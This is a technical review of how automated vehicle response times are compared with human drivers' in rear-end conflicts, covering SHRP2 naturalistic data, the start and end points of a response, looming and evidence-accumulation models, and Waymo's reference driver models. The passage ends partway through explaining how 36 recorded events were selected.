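# Comparing the response times of automated vehicles and human drivers in rear-end conflicts

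## Background: rear-end conflicts and the data on human drivers

A driver who follows another vehicle has to slow down when that vehicle brakes or is stopped in the lane. Automated vehicles now do the same on public roads, and one common way to judge them is to compare their response times with those of human drivers.

In an invented example, a van brakes without warning and an automated system behind it starts to brake 0.5 seconds later. People in a study take 1.25 seconds on average. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the average human driver would travel 15 metres further than the system before starting to brake, which is about three car lengths. The system may be the safer driver, at least behind a braking van, but the two response times alone are not enough to establish that. We would also need to know when timing started in each case, how close the vehicles were, who the people were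 and whether anybody would have crashed.

### The conflict and its two basic measures

*Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) follows earlier traffic research in defining a traffic conflict as a situation in which road users approach each other so closely that a crash is imminent if nobody changes their movement. In a rear-end conflict, the following vehicle will strike the lead vehicle unless someone changes speed or path. Engström and colleagues, who work at the driverless-car company Waymo, sort their cases into three types: the lead vehicle brakes unexpectedly, starts to leave the lane and then brakes, or is already slow or stationary as the follower closes in.

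In each type, researchers study the follower's response. The driver in front has a different task and much less chance to prevent the collision, so researchers treat the two roles separately. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, a 2022 company article, makes this distinction when it describes simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The company put its system in the place of the human drivers, and the system avoided or reduced the severity of every crash except those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. A short response time helps a car avoid hitting others, but how often others hit that car is a separate question.

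Two measures describe how tight a rear-end conflict is. The time gap is the distance to the lead vehicle divided by the follower's own speed. For a car 30 metres behind another at 20 metres per second:

time gap = 30 m ÷ 20 m/s = 1.5 s

Time to collision uses the closing speed instead, which is the difference between the two speeds. If the lead vehicle has slowed to 15 metres per second:

time to collision = 30 m ÷ (20 − 15) m/s = 6 s

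When both vehicles travel at the same speed, there is no time to collision, however close they are, because the distance between them is not shrinking. The time gap is still useful because it shows how much room the follower has if the lead vehicle brakes. Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second and eventually brake equally hard. The gap then shrinks only by the distance the follower covers between the lead vehicle's braking and its own. With a 30-metre gap, an automated system that responds in 0.5 seconds covers 10 metres in that time and stops 20 metres short of the lead vehicle, while a human driver who responds in 1.25 seconds covers 25 metres and stops 5 metres short. With a 20-metre gap, which is a time gap of one second, the human driver hits the lead vehicle and the automated system stops 10 metres short. Real drivers do not all brake equally hard, so this is a first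 approximation, but it shows that the same 0.75-second advantage can prevent a crash in one conflict and make no difference to whether there is a crash in another.

### Automated driving and driver assistance

Many ordinary cars already have equipment that responds to a lead vehicle. Kidd (2022), in *Improving the safety relevance of front crash prevention testing programs*, discusses the two main kinds, forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and notes that they help prevent rear-end crashes. Both are driver assistance systems, so a person still drives and has to supervise.

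An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task in at least some conditions. These systems are Levels 3 to 5 on the 0-to-5 scale maintained by the engineering body SAE International. Levels 3 and 4 work only in particular conditions, and at Level 3 the system may ask the driver to take back control. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) point out that the distinction between an ADS and lower levels of automation matters for safety because an ADS has no driver standing by as an immediate fallback. Emergency braking that comes on late can still improve on a driver who did nothing, whereas an ADS replaces the driver, so the natural comparison is with that driver.

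### Who makes the comparison

Developers have used human drivers as a benchmark partly because the industry has not agreed on how safe is safe enough. Engström and colleagues write that a developer can use a model of human response timing to derive the longest acceptable delay between a system's sensor input and its action, and to judge how well the system avoids collisions. A model used as such a standard is called a reference driver. Waymo and researchers at TU Delft introduced Waymo's newest one, ReD, in June 2026 (Waymo, 2026). ReD simulates when a careful and competent person would respond and whether that person would brake, swerve or do both. Waymo uses it to assess its own cars.

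Results of this kind can go into a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. In June 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for ADS, which centre on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an ADS has to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers have to support their case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The draft set no single pass mark, as Sidley notes, so a manufacturer cannot simply quote a response time below an official number, and somebody has to work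 out what a competent driver would have done.

Olleja and colleagues, at universities in Gothenburg and Leeds, tested the two reference driver models in an earlier UN regulation against real near-crashes. One model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and the other substantially earlier. Outside checks like this are particularly valuable because a company such as Waymo builds both the car and the human standard it measures the car against.

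### Where the human figures come from

Researchers can study how drivers respond in a driving simulator, on a test track or in ordinary traffic. In a simulator, they can give every participant the same emergency, at gaps that would be reckless on a road, and they know exactly when the brake lights came on. Simulators are less realistic, though, because nobody can get hurt, participants know they are in an experiment, and the view and motion are imitations. A test track provides a real car and real braking forces, but the event is still staged, and safety limits how dangerous it can be.

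Instructions also affect response times in both settings, because someone who has been told to press the pedal when a light comes on is waiting for the light. Waymo's 2022 article argues that controlled experiments overestimate how long people take to respond in conflicts that develop fast and underestimate it in conflicts that develop gradually.

Engström and colleagues trace the 1.25 seconds in the invented comparison to an influential 2000 paper by Green, which proposed response times of about 0.7 seconds for events that drivers expect, 1.25 for unexpected ones and 1.5 for a sudden intrusion. They contrast these values with a pooled analysis of simulator and field experiments in which a lead vehicle braked. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap when the lead vehicle braked accounted for 88% of the variation between studies. In some of the experiments,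 drivers therefore responded as quickly on average as the invented system.

Naturalistic driving data come from people driving instrumented vehicles in daily life, without instructions or staged events. The data include real danger, phone calls and tiredness, but researchers cannot control the conditions. Each conflict happens once, to one driver, and researchers must judge afterwards from the video what the driver was responding to. Crashes are also so rare that a study must record an enormous amount of driving to capture a useful number of them.

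### The SHRP2 study

The largest collection of this kind is the naturalistic driving study of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2), which the US Congress authorised in 2005. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute coordinated the study, and volunteers drove with the equipment on board between 2010 and 2013. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Naturalistic Driving Study*, the official report on the fieldwork, 3,092 main participants stayed for at least four months. Buffalo, Tampa and Seattle supplied about 700 each, Durham in North Carolina about 500, and Bloomington in Indiana and State College in Pennsylvania about 250 each. Participants were between 16 and 98 years old. Recruiters overrepresented the youngest and oldest drivers relative to the population because earlier research had linked those ages to a higher crash risk.

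Engström and colleagues put the continuous record at about 40 million miles. The Transportation Research Board gives about 50 million. The difference is probably trips that the institute had to discard. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016) report in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* that the institute kept about 85% of the trip files it reviewed, and that it discarded most of the others because the driver had not consented.

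Each vehicle carried cameras that filmed the road ahead, the driver's face, the driver's hands and the view to the right rear. Accelerometers and rotation sensors recorded the car's motion, GPS its position, and a forward radar the traffic in front. A button let drivers flag an incident and describe it aloud for 30 seconds. The equipment also read the car's own electronic network where it could, but only about half of the vehicles could report brake use, a real weakness for timing braking responses. The rest provided speed and accelerator position at most, and 421 of the 3,362 vehicles provided no network data. Engström and colleagues therefore had to infer the start of braking from when the car began to slow, using a signal sampled ten times a second.

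Olleja and colleagues also describe the radar data as "of relatively low quality". The record has gaps, the radar sometimes confused one vehicle with another, and some events have no radar record. The researchers estimated distances from the forward video and used the radar only to correct those estimates when the vehicles were closest. Any time gap or time to collision calculated this way is therefore an estimate with a margin of error.

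Because nobody could watch millions of trips in full, the institute's staff wrote programs, called triggers, to search the recordings for signs of an emergency. The most productive trigger flagged any moment when the car braked very hard, slowing at 0.65 g (about 6.4 metres per second squared) or more. Others looked for swerves, sharp changes in deceleration or milder braking on freeways. Staff also followed up reports from participants and presses of the incident button. They then checked the video, and confirmed only 22% of the events that the hard-braking trigger had flagged.

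This check used a broad definition of crashes and a narrow definition of near-crashes. Any contact that measurably transferred energy counted as a crash, as did running off the road, so many of the crashes are tyres clipping kerbs. A near-crash had to end without contact and require a rapid, unplanned evasive manoeuvre. Staff set less urgent conflicts aside. For each crash and near-crash, trained coders filled in 75 variables, including the start of the event, the driver's first reaction, drowsiness, the weather and side activities such as phone use. A second person reviewed every event.

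Hankey and colleagues tested the coders repeatedly, and agreement with expert coding averaged 88%. Two details matter for response times: the tests accepted a time mark as correct if it fell within a 200-millisecond window, and the "precipitating event" was among the variables on which coders were less consistent with their own earlier answers, at under 80%. The precipitating event is what set off the conflict, and it determines where the coded event begins.

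By 2016 the database held 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. Only 271 of the crashes were serious enough to report to the police. Later work raised the totals to more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes, according to *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods*. Engström and colleagues searched for rear-end events in which the participant's car was the striking vehicle and found 119 crashes and 3,669 near-crashes. A human reference for rear-end conflicts is therefore based almost entirely on drivers who avoided the collision, in events that a trigger detected.

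### What a sound comparison needs

The 0.5 and 1.25 seconds in the invented example are comparable only if both are measured between the same start and end points. Researchers disagree about when a human response begins, and the end point can also differ. In the figures of Engström and colleagues, the human response time ends when the car starts to slow, so it includes moving the foot to the pedal and the lag of the brakes. If the system's response time ends when the computer sends its command to brake, part of the 0.75-second difference is brake lag that only the human figure includes.

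The response times of the system and the human drivers also have to come from the same conflict. Average human response times differ by a second between experiments, largely because the time gap differs, so comparing a system's response at a short gap with human responses at a long one tells us little. One way to avoid this problem is to replay a recorded conflict with a different driver or system in the following vehicle.

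A comparison also depends on which human drivers it uses. Waymo's 2022 benchmark, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, though the company says no one is that consistently attentive. An average over all drivers would include some who were looking at a phone, so a system could respond faster than that average and still be slower than an attentive driver.

Response time is only one factor in whether a car crashes. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) separates a road user's ability to stay out of conflicts from the response once a conflict has begun. Response time matters only for the second, and a car that keeps a longer gap may seldom need a fast response. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had in the same areas, over more than 220 million driverless miles. That figure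 covers every kind of crash, including those in which someone else hit the Waymo car, so it can't be used to tell how much of the reduction came from braking sooner.

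## What a response time measures and what determines it

Measuring a response time requires choosing a start point and an end point. Traffic researchers traditionally adopted both from laboratory experiments, where they are easy to choose, and treated the time between them as a characteristic of the driver. In real traffic, the start point is often unclear, and the response time depends heavily on how fast the conflict develops.

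### The traditional account and its standard values

In the traditional account, a driver responds to a hazard in a fixed sequence: detect, identify, decide and respond. A driver behind a braking van, for example, notices a change ahead, recognises it as brake lights, chooses to brake rather than steer, and moves the right foot to the brake pedal. Researchers call the total time the perception-response time, or the brake reaction time if the driver responds by braking. Engström and colleagues trace the account to a branch of psychology that infers how the mind works from how long people take to react. The account suits experiments well because the experimenter chooses the stimulus and when it begins.

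The standard values for driver response time come from a 2000 article by Marc Green, a human-factors specialist, who reviewed many studies and concluded that response time depends mainly on how much the driver expected the event. His later web summary, *Driver Reaction Time*, divides each value into mental processing time and the time to move the foot from the accelerator to the brake.

| Event | Example | Response time | Mental part | Foot movement |
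|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | The driver knows that braking will probably be necessary | 0.70–0.75 s | about 0.5 s | 0.2 s |
| Unexpected but common | Brake lights on the car ahead | 1.25 s | just over 1 s | 0.2 s |
| Surprise | A pedestrian or car suddenly crosses close ahead | 1.5 s | 1.2 s | 0.3 s |

The values assume daylight and good visibility. Green gives the example of a car at 55 miles per hour (about 25 metres per second) whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to reach the brake. The car travels 37 metres in that time and 85 metres in total before it stops. Crash investigators use calculations like this to decide whether a driver could have stopped in time, and a developer could use the same table to set a target for an automated vehicle.

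In the same year, the traffic psychologist Heikki Summala objected that the table left out urgency. According to *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016), he pointed to evidence that drivers can brake within a second or less of a highly unexpected event if the situation is urgent enough. Green's slowest value was for surprises, but on Summala's evidence a driver can respond to an urgent surprise faster than the table's value for an ordinary brake light. Expectation and urgency could both matter, but a table sorted only by expectation gives the same 1.25 seconds whether the brake lights are 15 metres ahead or 100.

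Green has since conceded most of this. His web summary still gives the old values, but it opens with a warning that the 2000 article, which has more than 1,300 citations, leaves readers with the wrong impression. He now writes that a standard value "cannot and does not exist", and that investigators can hardly ever work out an exact value for a real crash, partly because they cannot know when to start timing. He adds that a response time means little unless we also know how hard the driver then braked. He compares a slow response to a fuel gauge on empty, which shows that something is wrong but is not the reason the car stopped. If a driver responded too late to avoid a crash, someone still has to find out why, and the reason may be poor visibility or a mistaken expectation.

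### When the clock starts

In its road-design guidance, AASHTO (1994), the association of US state highway officials, defines brake reaction time as the time from when the driver recognises a hazard to when the driver applies the brakes. However, nobody else can observe when the driver recognises the hazard.

Paul Olson and Michael Sivak tried to get around the problem in a 1986 experiment that crash investigators still quote. Green describes the procedure in *Let's Get Real About Perception-Response Time*. Olson and Sivak placed a block of foam on the road where drivers would see it only as they came up a hill, and instruments recorded where each driver released the accelerator and pressed the brake. Each driver then repeated the route and told the experimenter where the block first came into view. The researchers divided the distance from that point to where the driver had braked by the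 car's speed, and the median time to press the brake was about 1.1 seconds. But the drivers knew about the block on the second run, so the measurement started where they saw it when looking for an obstacle and ended where they had braked when they were not.

Green contrasts response times measured from when the driver first perceives the hazard with those measured from the first opportunity to see it. The two agree closely if the driver is looking straight ahead in daylight. If the driver is checking a mirror when the vehicle ahead brakes, the first opportunity comes well before the driver perceives the hazard, so the time measured from that opportunity includes the rest of the glance.

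Neither clock works when the driver sees the hazard but has no reason to act yet. Green, and Engström and colleagues, both illustrate this with a tollbooth example that they credit to the psychologists Fajen and Devaney. Suppose a driver at 65 miles per hour sees a tollbooth a mile ahead and later brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. Braking starts about 210 metres from the booth, some 48 seconds after the driver first saw it. Those 48 seconds are not a response time, because the driver was waiting until it was worth braking. Fajen and Devaney's *Perceptual learning and the visual control of braking* reports an experiment in which people had to wait until the last possible moment before slamming on the brakes. With practice, they learned to rely on better visual cues. When people deliberately brake at the last moment, the delay reflects their judgement of distance and speed more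 than how fast they react.

In car following, too, the response time depends on which event starts the clock. When two cars approach a red light, the driver behind expects the leader to brake and may start to slow before the leader's brake lights come on. That driver's response time is negative if the clock starts at the brake lights. In another case described by Engström and colleagues, the leader slows to leave the road, and the driver behind lets the gap shrink, expecting the leader to be out of the lane soon. Then something blocks the exit and the leader stops. Suppose the brake lights come on at 0 seconds, the leader stops unexpectedly at 4 seconds and the driver behind brakes at 5 seconds. The response time is 5 seconds if measured from the brake lights, but 1 second if measured from the unexpected stop.

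Engström and colleagues propose measuring response time from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected the other vehicle to do before the conflict, for instance to carry on at the same speed. They call this surprising evidence. When a leader brakes in the lane, it is the first surprising brake light or the first surprising slowing that the follower can see, whichever comes earlier. Brake lights on a freeway with no traffic ahead would count as surprising. If a queue is in plain view, the road runs downhill, or the leader tapped the brakes a few seconds before, the lights are not surprising, and response time is measured from when the leader slows in a way the driver did not expect.

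By this definition, the driver approaching a tollbooth has no response time, because nothing contradicts their belief and no collision is near. Even a surprised driver may have no response time if the other vehicle is far away, since the driver only needs to revise the belief and make a new plan. Engström and colleagues accept this, and say that response time is meaningful only in traffic conflicts, where the driver has to act at once.

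In the study by Engström and colleagues, annotators decided what the driver expected by watching video and following written rules, so the method relies on their judgement of what a typical driver in that place would expect. A driver used to French roads might expect something different from one used to American roads, and Engström and colleagues acknowledge that their rules leave out such differences.

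Surprise can also be calculated, which takes out some of the judgement. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, use a model that has learned from real traffic to predict where each vehicle will be in the next few seconds, as a spread of probabilities over positions. One of their measures is surprisal, which comes from information theory:

surprisal = −log(probability of what happened, according to the earlier prediction)

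With natural logarithms, an event with a predicted probability of 90% has a surprisal of 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6. The researchers tried several such measures on a recording in which a car stopped abruptly in the middle of a right turn with another car behind it. They expected the measures to peak when the lead car braked.

With their method, the analyst must still choose how old the prediction should be. A prediction made two seconds earlier may miss the braking, while one made a fraction of a second earlier may already include it. With one of their new measures, older predictions produced larger peaks that began earlier. If response time is measured from when surprise begins to rise, its starting point therefore depends on this choice. The calculation makes the choice explicit and applies it to every conflict in the same way, which improves on separate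 judgements by annotators, but it cannot show what a particular driver was expecting.

### When the clock stops

Researchers have stopped timing at different points when a driver brakes. In a braking response, the foot leaves the accelerator, touches the brake pedal and presses it down, the brakes engage, and the car begins to slow. Green notes that most studies stop timing when the foot touches the pedal. The definition of response time in J2944, an SAE standard, includes the movement of the foot, and the SHRP2 times of Engström and colleagues include both that movement and the delay in the brakes.

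Green estimates that pressing the pedal and engaging the brakes takes about 0.3 seconds in an emergency, and notes that recent data suggest a longer time. Most calculations add half a second for trucks with air brakes, which take longer to engage. A human response time that ends at deceleration can thus be 0.3 seconds longer than one that ends at the pedal, a quarter of Green's value for brake lights, even when the drivers do not differ.

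Experience also affects the parts of a response time differently. In a simulator experiment reported in *Effects of working memory load and repeated scenario exposure*, drivers encountered the same braking lead vehicle several times. Once they had seen the event and come to expect it, they released the accelerator much sooner but took just as long to move their foot to the brake. This is one reason to distrust averages from experiments that repeat an emergency with the same people.

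Markkula and colleagues also worked with recordings that lacked pedal data, so they used the car's acceleration to find the start of braking. They fitted a line with three parts to each event: a constant level, a steady increase in deceleration, and another constant level. They took the start of the increase as the start of braking. The line fitted well in 282 of 301 events. They then compared this moment with the driver's first visible reaction on video, such as a change of posture or facial expression or a leg movement. The two were within half a second of each other in 176 of 192 events, and the median difference was zero. The two methods therefore give similar end points on average, although half a second is a wide margin for a single event.

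Braking also builds up gradually, and some drivers in these recordings braked in steps. The deceleration rose faster when the situation was more urgent at the moment of braking. Markkula and colleagues ask when braking starts if a driver needs two seconds to reach full braking. They regard this as more of a practical problem than a flaw in the concept, which seems right, since an analyst can pick one rule and state it. Applying the rule to thousands of events is harder. Liu, Engström and Markkula observe in *Automated Brake Onset Detection in Naturalistic Driving Data* that studies have relied on annotators or pedal signals, and that neither method works for large datasets that lack those signals.

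### Why urgency sets the time

The driver behind a braking vehicle has two main signs of the braking, brake lights and looming. Brake lights are either on or off, so they look the same for a gentle touch of the pedal as for an emergency stop. Looming, the growth of the lead vehicle's image in the driver's eye, gives the driver information about how serious the situation is.

Looming follows from simple geometry. A vehicle of width W at distance d fills an angle of about W ÷ d radians in the driver's view, as long as the angle is small. If the distance is shrinking at a closing speed v, the angle grows at this rate:

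looming ≈ W × v ÷ d²

When a vehicle 1.8 metres wide is 30 metres ahead and the closing speed is 5 metres per second, looming is 1.8 × 5 ÷ 900 = 0.01 radians per second, or a little over half a degree per second. At 15 metres and the same closing speed, it is 0.04 radians per second. Looming is therefore faint for most of an approach and then rises steeply.

Researchers often divide looming by the angle itself, and the width then drops out:

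relative looming = (W × v ÷ d²) ÷ (W ÷ d) = v ÷ d

This is one divided by the time to collision. In the example it is 5 ÷ 30, or about 0.17 per second, for a time to collision of 6 seconds. A driver can pick up this quantity from the growing image of the vehicle ahead without knowing its distance, speed or size.

Suppose a driver always brakes 0.4 seconds after relative looming reaches 0.2 per second, which corresponds to a time to collision of 5 seconds. Both cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the leader brakes at 5 metres per second squared. With a time gap of one second, relative looming reaches 0.2 per second after 0.7 seconds, so the driver brakes 1.1 seconds after the brake lights come on. With a time gap of 2.5 seconds, the driver brakes after 2.1 seconds, or after 3.5 seconds if the leader brakes half as hard. The driver reacts to the same cue with the same delay in all three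 cases, and the response times differ because the conflict takes different amounts of time to become visible.

Experiments show the same dependence. Engström, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses*, give the details of the pooled analysis behind the 88% figure. It covered six studies of drivers following a vehicle that braked, five in simulators and one on the road, and compared people who only drove with people who also did something mentally demanding, such as a phone conversation or a memory task. For ten experimental conditions, the analysis estimated the time gap at the moment the leader braked. It then fitted a line to the average response times of each group, here in seconds:

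driving only: response time = 0.29 + 0.45 × time gap

with a mental task: response time = −0.11 + 0.88 × time gap

The time gap accounted for 89% of the variation between averages in the first group and 88% in the second. The mental task adds only about 0.04 seconds to the response time at a gap of one second, but 0.7 seconds at a gap of 2.5 seconds. The experimenter's choice of gap can therefore determine whether a phone call looks harmless or dangerous. The gap may also explain part of the effect researchers have attributed to age, since in two of the studies the older drivers responded more slowly but also kept longer gaps.

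Those percentages describe study averages, and individual drivers within a study varied a good deal more. Several of the original papers reported the gap incompletely, so the analysis uses estimates for them, and one study timed the release of the accelerator while the rest timed braking. The line for undistracted drivers still predicted the results of two experiments outside the pool reasonably well. Drivers took 0.80 seconds on average at a gap of about 1.3 seconds and 1.06 seconds at a gap of about 2 seconds, while the line gives 0.86 and 1.18 seconds.

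Drivers often respond faster when a conflict is more urgent, but not always. Green cites a car-following study in which the average response time fell from 3.01 to 1.35 seconds as the gap shortened and the leader braked harder. But he says drivers may hesitate for a long time or never respond when every option is bad, for example when a truck blocks the whole road with oncoming traffic on one side and a ditch on the other. Fear of losing control at high speed can have a similar effect. Most rear-end conflicts leave the driver an obvious option, braking, which may be why response times shorten so clearly with urgency in these conflicts.

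### Braking in recorded emergencies

Markkula and colleagues looked for the same dependence in ordinary traffic. They studied 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in rear-end conflicts. Of these, 257 came from cars in the SHRP2 study. The other 100 came from cameras in cars, trucks and buses in a driver-safety programme for commercial fleets, mostly in the United States and some in Africa. The researchers calculated looming from the width of the lead vehicle in the video and used annotations of where the driver was looking.

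The analysis left out 34 events, including 11 in which the driver was still looking away at the moment of collision or closest approach. Those 11 drivers had no response time to measure, so the results describe only drivers who looked up before that moment. The driver braked in 309 of the remaining 323 events, only steered in four, and did nothing in ten, all of which ended in a crash.

Response time depended strongly on what the driver saw when last looking back at the road. In 142 of the events with usable timing, relative looming had already reached 0.2 per second by then. The driver started braking within a second in all but one of these, and after 0.42 seconds on average. Responses tended to be faster when looming was stronger. The average is well below the 1.5 seconds Green gives for surprises, which these events surely were.

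The average of 0.42 seconds is surprisingly short, given that it runs until the car slows and so includes the time for the driver's foot to move and the brakes to act. Markkula and colleagues suggest that some drivers may have noticed the looming from the corner of the eye and begun to respond before they looked up. If so, timing started too late for those drivers and the average is too short. Individual times are also imprecise, because the fleet data have only four samples a second, and in some events the recorded speed changed only once a second.

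In the other 122 events, the driver was watching the road while looming was still below 0.2. Response timing varied much more in these events. After looming reached 0.2, 66% of the drivers braked within a second and 18% braked later than that, while 16% had already braked before it reached that level. The late group seems to include drivers with a strong but mistaken expectation. For example, the researchers saw a video in which the lead vehicle signalled to leave the motorway and then stopped in the lane.

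Brake lights explained little about when drivers braked. In 59% of these 264 events, the lead vehicle's brake lights were already on throughout the driver's last look at the road, and in 7% they were off throughout. They came on during that look in only 34%. Even then, more than half of the drivers braked over a second after the lights came on, and some braked five or six seconds after, so it would be odd to call their braking a reaction to the lights.

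Markkula and colleagues note that drivers who braked early avoided a near-crash and never entered the data, so the late braking may result from how the events were selected. They argue that selection could explain why so few drivers braked below a looming level of 0.2, but not why most of the rest braked so soon after looming exceeded it. They also used the pattern to predict average response times in four simulator studies, where no such selection occurs, and accounted for 73% of the variation. Selection therefore probably did not produce the link with urgency. It could still have raised the level of looming at which drivers seem to respond, and they accept that some of this bias may remain. In routine driving, people brake at lower levels.

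In the laboratory, people who expect looming can detect it at about 0.003 radians per second. Muttart, Messerschmidt and Gillen (2005), in *Relationship Between Relative Velocity Detection and Driver Response Times*, found in earlier data and in a laptop simulator that drivers responded slowly until looming passed about 0.006 and quickly after that. The corresponding figure in the recorded emergencies was about 0.02. A fixed threshold in the eye cannot differ by a factor of six between settings, so something else has to determine how much looming is enough to prompt a response.

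### How evidence adds up to a decision

Evidence accumulation offers an explanation. The idea comes from psychology and neuroscience, where many experiments support it: a person adds up uncertain evidence over time and acts when the total reaches a certain level. A driver who sees weak evidence takes a while to get there, and a driver who sees strong evidence gets there quickly. Engström and colleagues write it as an equation for the total, A:

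dA/dt = k × s(t) + λ × A(t) + v(t)

The driver starts to brake or steer when A reaches a threshold T, which they set to 1.

The left-hand side is how fast the total changes. The surprise, s(t), is close to zero while the other vehicle does what the driver expects. The gain, k, determines how much each bit of surprise adds to the total, and it might be lower in a tired driver. The term with λ is leakage, and λ has to be negative for the total to drain away when no new evidence arrives. The last term, v(t), is random noise, so the total can reach the threshold at different times in two runs of the same conflict. A driver with a low threshold responds fast but also brakes unnecessarily, while a driver with a high one may brake too late.

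If surprise stays at a constant level s and we ignore noise, the total rises until the leak cancels the input, and stops at k × s ÷ |λ|. When s is small enough that this level is below the threshold, the driver never brakes, however long the situation lasts. A leaky accumulator can therefore look as if it had a threshold for looming, although it contains none.

A simpler version of the model shows why urgency matters. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2019) defines surprise as the relative looming the driver sees minus the relative looming the driver expected. Its model has no other input and multiplies surprise by a gain of 2.7, chosen using earlier simulator experiments. Relative looming is closing speed divided by distance, which is also the rate at which the logarithm of the distance falls. If the driver expects no looming,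 the accumulated total without noise is therefore 2.7 × ln(starting distance ÷ current distance). The simulated driver brakes when this total reaches 1, which happens when the gap has shrunk by 31%, whatever its starting size.

In the three earlier cases, that happens 1.6 seconds after the leader brakes at a one-second gap, 2.5 seconds after at the 2.5-second gap, and 3.5 seconds after when the leader brakes half as hard. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested the model in a new simulator experiment and had to refit it because real drivers responded faster than the model. As in the model, drivers braked sooner when the leader braked harder.

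The same experiment tested the effect of expectation. Some participants drove with ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed regardless of the car ahead. Others used adaptive cruise control, which normally slows for the car ahead but in this test failed without warning. The lead car behaved the same way in both conditions, but the drivers with adaptive cruise control braked later. One explanation is that they expected the system to brake, so looming surprised them less at first. Another is that supervising a machine makes people less alert, which would lower the gain. Both versions of the model fitted the results well. The version based on expectation is slightly better supported because it worked with the settings from ordinary cruise control, while the other needed a new gain.

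Engström, Markkula and colleagues use the accumulator to explain why a phone call delays drivers' responses more at long gaps. In their model, the total grows from two sources, looming and the leader's brake lights. Drivers who are concentrating on the road, and who have learned in the experiment to wait for brake lights, can give the lights extra weight. With the fitted values and no looming or noise, the lights alone would bring such a driver to the threshold after about 3.2 seconds. They would never do so for a driver busy with another task, who has to wait for looming, which arrives late when the gap is long. The researchers fitted the model only to averages from studies and meant it as a demonstration. If it is right, drivers on real roads who do not expect an emergency are closer to the distracted group, and their response times depend even more on the gap than laboratory figures indicate.

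Accumulation also explains why response times vary in the recorded emergencies. When the leader is far away, looming is too weak to accumulate. As the distance shrinks, it starts to accumulate slowly, so noise has time to make one driver brake much earlier than another. Close to the leader, the total rises quickly and almost everyone brakes within a short time, so a driver who looks up only then responds fast and predictably. Drivers with strong reasons to expect no trouble need more looming before they brake, so they respond later.

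In this account, Green and Summala were both right, because expectation changes how much the evidence counts and urgency changes how fast it arrives. The support for accumulator models is less independent than the number of papers suggests, because Engström or Markkula is an author of nearly all the accumulator studies described here, and several of them use the same simulator experiments. The models also have adjustable settings, and a good fit to data that helped to set them is weaker support than a successful prediction. The link between urgency and response time is better supported, because Summala, Green and Muttart's group reached it without accumulator models.

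### Whether to keep the idea of a response time

If drivers brake when a total reaches a threshold, one can calculate when they will brake without measuring time from a starting event. Markkula and colleagues come close to proposing this. They argue that the usual response times for surprises mostly measure how long a conflict took to develop after an event that a researcher chose as its beginning. The model in *A quantitative driver model of pre-crash brake onset and control* (2017) does not need these response times. Its simulated driver keeps adjusting the brake to reduce the accumulated difference between expected and actual looming. The simulations reproduced both when drivers began to brake and how fast they increased the braking in recorded near-crashes and crashes. Engström and colleagues acknowledge that their framework could also be taken to make response time unnecessary.

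Response times are still useful for some purposes. Even Markkula and colleagues consider it sensible to speak of a reaction time when a driver looks up and finds a serious conflict already under way, because the end of the glance is a natural starting point. Replacing response times with accumulator models is also difficult in practice. Calculating surprise by computer for any kind of conflict requires the precise positions of the other road users, which the SHRP2 data do not include. Annotators can mark the first surprising evidence on ordinary video, and Engström and colleagues used such marks to derive a formula that gives a longer response time when the evidence builds up more slowly. Engineers who have to limit the delay between a sensor reading and braking also need a time in seconds, with a stated starting point.

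When two drivers face the same conflict, the difference between their response times in seconds stays the same wherever we start the clock, but the ratio changes. A claim that an automated system responds in "half the time" or "a fifth of the time" therefore depends on the starting point. Suppose the system brakes 0.5 seconds after a van's brake lights come on and a human driver brakes 1.25 seconds after. If we start the clock 0.3 seconds later, when the van visibly slows, the times become 0.2 and 0.95 seconds. The system still brakes 0.75 seconds earlier, but the human's response time goes from two and a half times the system's to nearly five times.

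The objection is strongest when an average response time from one set of conflicts is applied to another, because the average depends heavily on the conflicts. Newer reference driver models such as Waymo's ReD avoid this problem by simulating when the driver would brake in the conflict being assessed.

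## Deriving a human reference from recorded crashes and near-crashes

Because people respond faster in some conflicts than in others, a human reference needs a response time for each conflict. Engström and colleagues built such a reference from SHRP2 recordings. For 36 rear-end events, they measured how quickly the evidence of danger built up and how long the driver took to respond, and fitted a straight line relating the two. Anyone who measures the build-up in a new conflict can use the line to estimate a human response time. Waymo uses this line to set the response timing of its NIEON reference driver, so the choices behind those 36 events affect every comparison with NIEON.

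### From 3,788 events to 36

Engström and colleagues drew events at random from the 119 crashes and 3,669 near-crashes in their SHRP2 search and kept those that met four conditions:

- The driver had to brake harder than usual, at the onset of the conflict or shortly after, to avoid a collision.
- The forward camera had to show the onset, without fog or darkness in the way.
- The video had to be clear enough to measure the lead vehicle's width.
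- A lead vehicle that was turning off or changing lanes had to keep more than half of its width in the original lane.

The condition about braking is meant to exclude conflicts that only inattention made dangerous. If a lead vehicle slows gently while the driver behind is reading a message, that driver may brake hard. A SHRP2 trigger will flag the event, although an attentive driver would have had no trouble. Engström and colleagues acknowledge that the test is crude and only partly removes this bias.

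The researchers sampled four crashes and 100 near-crashes, which kept the proportion of crashes about the same as in the full pool. They worked through only 60 of these events because each one took so much manual work, and they lost 24 of the 60 in the process.

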